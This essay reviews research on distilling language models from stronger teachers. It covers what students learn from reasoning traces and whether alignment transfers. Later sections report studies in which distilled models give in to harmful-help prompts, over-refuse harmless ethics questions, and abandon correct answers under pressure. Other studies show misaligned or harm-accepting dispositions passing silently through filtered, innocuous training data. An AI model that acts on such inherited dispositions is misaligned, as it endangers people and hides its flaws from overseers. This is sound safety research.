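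Developers released many small reasoning models in the following weeks, which reminded Wolfe of the rush after LLaMA that produced Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. The evidence was much better this time because the models were graded against answer keys instead of on a judge's overall impression. The students also started from far stronger base models, as the Berkeley group had recommended. Imitators could read R1's full chain of thought, whereas OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its own reasoning models.

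### What the students learn from a trace

Orca had left it unclear whether the amount or the kind of data made the difference. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on only 17,000 traces from R1, a third as many examples as Alpaca's dataset had. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, so a larger dataset was evidently not essential for a model that good.

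They then took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the assistant on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
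| All phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Reasoning deleted, explained solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

A single AIME problem moves the average by almost a point, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones are informative. Training on shuffled traces produces no gain, even though they contain the same steps and the same amount of text as intact ones, so the benefit of training depended on the order of the reasoning.

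The row that keeps only the explained solution is the closest match here to Orca's data, and training on it made the assistant worse. Explanations may still have helped Orca, because the Qwen assistant could already explain its answers, while the 2023 LLaMA base model had no training as an assistant. The experiment also lacks a version with bare answers, so the contribution of Orca's explanations remains unmeasured.

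Li and colleagues also saw the style-copying that the Berkeley group had described. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words like "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before, but its accuracy didn't improve. After training on shuffled traces, it began over 92% of its responses with such a word, before it had written anything to reconsider.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the test of wrong answers on a larger scale. A small Qwen model attempted 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Models trained only on the incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct ones. Training on incorrect traces even improved accuracy on the same problems those traces had answered wrongly, by 21.5 points in one case,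 compared with 23.3 points for training on correct traces.

The variety of problems also mattered little. With the total number of traces held roughly constant, 500 problems sampled 128 times each worked about as well as 16,000 problems sampled four times each. This goes against Wolfe's diagnosis, at least for mathematics. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organise knowledge they already have. But their main teacher had only four billion parameters, about as many as some of its students, so it had little knowledge that they lacked.

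### Does distillation add knowledge?

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, approach this by separating accuracy from capability. Accuracy is the chance of a right answer in one attempt. Capability is the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

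$$p_{i,k} = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

A model might solve one question half the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and zero, average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both questions, while the trained one could solve only the first.

Kim and colleagues compared a base model with two distilled versions, one that DeepSeek had made with its 800,000 examples and one they made themselves using only questions the base model could already answer at least occasionally. Accuracy rose in both, but only DeepSeek's version showed a meaningful gain in capability, and theirs did worse on the hardest questions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solves problems that its base model can't, even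 when the base model gets as many attempts as the test allows.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge. They may be right, but DeepSeek's version also had far more training data, so both the amount and the content of the data differed, as they did in Orca.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) tests a student model that clearly lacked the skill being taught, which was predicting the product of a chemical reaction. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, got 1.2% right, and worked examples in the prompt barely helped. The researchers showed a much stronger model, Kimi K3, 40,000 reactions with their products and had it explain each one. After fine-tuning on these explanations, the student scored 31.0%. Further training on its own successful attempts raised this to 42.8%, compared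 with 57.4% for Kimi K3.

A stronger 27-billion-parameter student, trained on the same explanations, surpassed the teacher through distillation alone. That fits the Berkeley group's view that the base model sets much of the limit. Surpassing the teacher is less impressive than it sounds, because the dataset often omits a necessary reagent. When one is missing, Kimi K3, which was not trained on the dataset, tends to conclude that no reaction occurs, while a student can learn from the training examples what is usually left out.

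### What distilled models fail to learn

Before training, the small chemistry model used phrases such as "let me reconsider" in every reasoning trace. Only 11% of the explanations from its teacher, Kimi K3, contained such a phrase. After distillation, the student had adopted the teacher's style and used one in only 13% of its own. Asking it to think longer or consider alternatives didn't make it more accurate.

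The model also changed correct answers when challenged. When Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, accuracy fell by 3.7 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer. After the later training on its own output, the drop was 9.2 points, so imitation can't be the only cause.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether student models learn to reason longer on harder problems. They compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems, using R1, its six distilled students and the students' pre-distillation versions. Distillation raised the students' average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%, but lowered the correlation between their reasoning length and human response times from 0.53 to 0.34. R1's correlation was 0.64. The students wrote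 more after distillation, but they matched length to difficulty less closely than R1 did.

Hu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that students lengthen their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem. The figure comes from each model's average number of tokens per correct answer, which can't show what happens on individual problems. The student that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ's traces wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,000 on the much harder AIME, so students can learn to adjust the length of their reasoning to difficulty, at least roughly.

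Gains in one area don't always carry over to others, either. The model that Li and colleagues trained on 17,000 R1 traces kept nearly all of its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but its score on school mathematics in several languages dropped from 42.3% to 33.7%. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped on most tasks but did little for some logic puzzles, where using a stronger teacher didn't reliably help. On some tasks, at least one student did worse after distillation than before.

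Part of the trouble may be that a student trained on a teacher's text only ever practises continuing good reasoning. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation the training data didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher assesses every token of it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that many leading developers now use this method, mostly to combine several specialist models into one. Their reason is that feedback on every token teaches faster than the single reward that reinforcement learning gives for a whole attempt. In the notation used earlier for distillation, with $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

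$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta} \left[ \sum_{t} \sum_{v \in V} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}$ means an average over answers generated by the student. The loss is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match at every point, and large where the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. According to Hugging Face, the developers of Qwen3 got better results this way than with reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time. However, the method requires $q$, which an imitator working through an API usually can't get.

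## Whether imitation transfers alignment

In Part Three of the history series, Wolfe called imitation "(arguably) a form of alignment" and added in a footnote, "I'm not 100% sure". Imitation closely resembles supervised fine-tuning, one of the two alignment methods Wolfe listed, and developers often take their fine-tuning examples from a stronger model. But Wolfe thought one could just as well call imitation generic fine-tuning.

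Wolfe defines alignment as producing text that fits what users want, which includes following instructions, avoiding harmful output and not lying. An imitation model could learn one of these without the others. The first imitation models did learn to follow instructions. Gudibande and colleagues write that plain LLaMA and GPT-2 often failed to do so, while their imitation models stayed on task. But the same models made confident factual errors, so learning to follow instructions didn't make them truthful. The evidence on harmful output is harder to interpret.

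### Toxicity in the first imitation models

Gudibande and colleagues also tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, and scored the results automatically with the Perspective API. The imitation models were significantly less toxic than plain LLaMA, and their toxicity scores, unlike their benchmark accuracy, improved with more imitation data. The scores all lie roughly between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 means no toxicity. The group attributes the improvement to OpenAI having trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic output and decline questionable requests, which the imitation models then learned to do as well.

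That is probably right, but the test measures offensive language, not whether a model would help someone do harm. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to reply to an offensive sentence as an assistant does, rather than continue it with more offensive text as a base model does. Training on any polite answers might have had a similar effect.

Wolfe discusses the paper in Part Three but doesn't mention this result there or in the Orca post, although the result is directly relevant to the question in the footnote. The Orca post covers tests of writing, comprehension and reasoning, but none of toxicity or truthfulness.

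### LIMA and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

In Part Three, Wolfe calls imitation a "short cut" and argues that open models need serious alignment work of their own. The first example is LIMA, a model from Meta and several universities. To build it, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent helpful tone, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

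Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% against text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. These ratings are again overall impressions, so they have the same weakness as the early ratings of imitation models.

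From this, Zhou and colleagues argue for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Wolfe presents the hypothesis favourably, without noticing that it is in tension with the case against imitation. If alignment is mostly format, and imitation copies format well, then imitation should transfer most of a model's alignment. LIMA's training even used the same loss function as imitation does, and differed mainly in that people wrote most of the answers.

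The hypothesis fits the 2023 results fairly well. A student can copy layout, tone and a habit of declining, but whether it answers truthfully depends on what it knows. LIMA's own safety test, which Wolfe doesn't mention, suggests that avoiding harm takes more than learning a format. Only 13 of the training examples showed the model refusing all or part of a request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a tiny sample. Still, a model can learn how to word a refusal from a handful of examples and remain poor at recognising when to refuse.

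Others have questioned the hypothesis itself. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 LIMA examples improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 far less on school mathematics and multi-step questions than 1,000 examples of those tasks did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a base model and its chat version is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial.

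### What preference training adds

Wolfe's second example is Llama 2-Chat, which Meta aligned with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers fine-tuned the model on 27,540 examples of their own instead of using millions from third parties. They stopped there partly because the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those their annotators wrote. They then focused on collecting comparisons, 1,418,091 in total. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two answers from the model.

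These choices train a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the basic loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because it is hard for a single model to score both well when they conflict. It then trained the chat model to produce answers that they score highly.

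Unlike a model that copies a teacher's answers, Meta's chat model learns from its own answers, both good and bad, and Meta collected new comparisons of them each time the model improved. Annotators also wrote adversarial prompts. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, which shows that the annotators were finding the model's weak spots. An imitator who collects ordinary conversations would seldom find those weak spots.

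Wolfe concludes that "SFT alone only gets us so far" and that each round of RLHF improved the model drastically. But the contrast with imitation is less sharp than Wolfe suggests. In one of its methods, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best, and fine-tuned on that. Meta sampled only from its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller chat models on those answers, so the smaller models got part of their alignment by imitating a larger one. Meta left studying the effect of this for future work.

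### Safety in distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek's six distilled models allow a larger test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each with an ordinary assistant of the same family and size. Their Chinese-language benchmark has multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognises risky content, and open questions that it should refuse to answer. The figures are percentages.

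| Family and size | Risk recognition, assistant | Risk recognition, distilled | Harmful replies, assistant | Harmful replies, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math, 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen Math, 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

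Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation harms safety. Of the six student models, four are worse at recognising risky content and all six are worse at recognising discrimination, but four give fewer harmful replies.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues treat the assistants as the models DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek's own paper lists plain base models for every student except the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the other five had no assistant training to lose. The 32-billion-parameter student's 82% may therefore reflect safety behaviour that it partly picked up from R1. Only the last row is a true before-and-after comparison, and there recognition got worse while harmful replies halved.

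Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, again tested models on RealToxicityPrompts, using 1,200 of its most provocative openings. Average toxicity was 17.7% for ordinary assistants, 20.3% for distilled reasoning models, and 41.9% for models that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The models in the last group also refused 83% of harmless ethics questions and answered almost no factual questions correctly, so their training may have damaged them more generally.

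The distilled models did much worse on prompts designed to get harmful help, resisting 20% of these attacks compared with 80% for the assistants. A model can evidently stay polite and still assist with harmful requests, which is a reason not to read too much into the 2023 toxicity result. However, some of Kini and colleagues' comparisons have the same flaw as Zhang and colleagues', because they compare a distilled model with an assistant it didn't start from.

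*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies student models that already refused harmful requests. Training them on a teacher model's examples of harmless tasks made them better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Even when a distilled model refuses, its refusal can be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined the 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1. For some prompts, the decision to refuse depended on the first sentence of the model's reasoning, and two openings with nearly the same meaning consistently led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student model trained on reasoning traces may acquire "the form of deliberation without its full function". The Berkeley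 group had said something similar about ChatGPT's style, but here it is a conjecture, because the two models differ in many ways besides distillation.

Developers can also deliberately use imitation to improve safety. In one experiment in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became 25.3% safer after training on data from a newer Qwen model. But whenever the researchers trained a model this way on output from a different model family, its reasoning got noticeably worse.

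### Traits passed through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits even when the training data doesn't visibly contain them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

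Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. The teacher is then a slightly altered copy of the student, and training the student to match any of the teacher's output tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on, but it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model learned a preference for wolves from data that included Qwen's usual system message. It named wolves 50.4% of the time with that message but only 12.9% of the time with no system message, compared with 8.9% before training.

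Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect by fine-tuning a whole model, though a far smaller one. They also found it between different models, where it was usually weak. Among students whose preference for the chosen animal was stronger than in every control model, the median increase in that preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting parameters and were pre-trained on data in a different order. An imitator who trains LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers is in the second situation, or one even less favourable.

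Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, obtained a similar result with harmful behaviour instead of a love of wolves. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to give bad medical or sports guidance, which made 83.3% of their answers misaligned on average. These teachers then answered harmless prompts on many topics, and another model filtered out every answer that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining answers were misaligned 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original assistant. When the teachers answered mathematics problems instead, the students were misaligned 25.6% of the time, even with over six times as many examples.

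An aligned teacher also brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour. But teacher and student again began as the same model, so these figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary imitation model.

The experiment closest to ordinary imitation is in Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They used 22 short scenarios to make one copy of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another copy less willing. Both copies and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, a set with no harmful requests or refusals, and used them to train student models from three other model lines. They tested the students on scenarios in which an agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two of the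 students avoided the harm, before and after a later round of preference training.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, after preference training | Granite-4.1-8B | Granite-4.1-8B, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 65.5 |
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 72.5 |
| Harm-avoiding | 58.7 | – | 51.5 | – |

The teacher's disposition shifted both students' scores by more than 20 points, although nothing in the answers concerned safety. Part of the signal came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two altered teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the loss shrank the gap by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap.

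The effect was weaker with a teacher from the Mistral family, and one student of that teacher hardly changed. The effect also followed no consistent pattern on standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A student can thus inherit how its teacher weighs harm against success without inheriting its refusals, and a developer who tests only refusals would miss this.

Tang and Yen's attempts to repair the students support Wolfe's view that imitation doesn't replace alignment work. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8%, but it also reduced the students' accuracy, so the data or the training settings may have been at fault. Preference training, which used pairs of better and worse answers, raised harm avoidance in every student. For Granite, it had more effect than the choice of teacher, since the harm-accepting teacher's student ended with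 much higher harm avoidance than the unmodified teacher's student had at the start. The Qwen student with the harm-accepting teacher still ended below that starting level.
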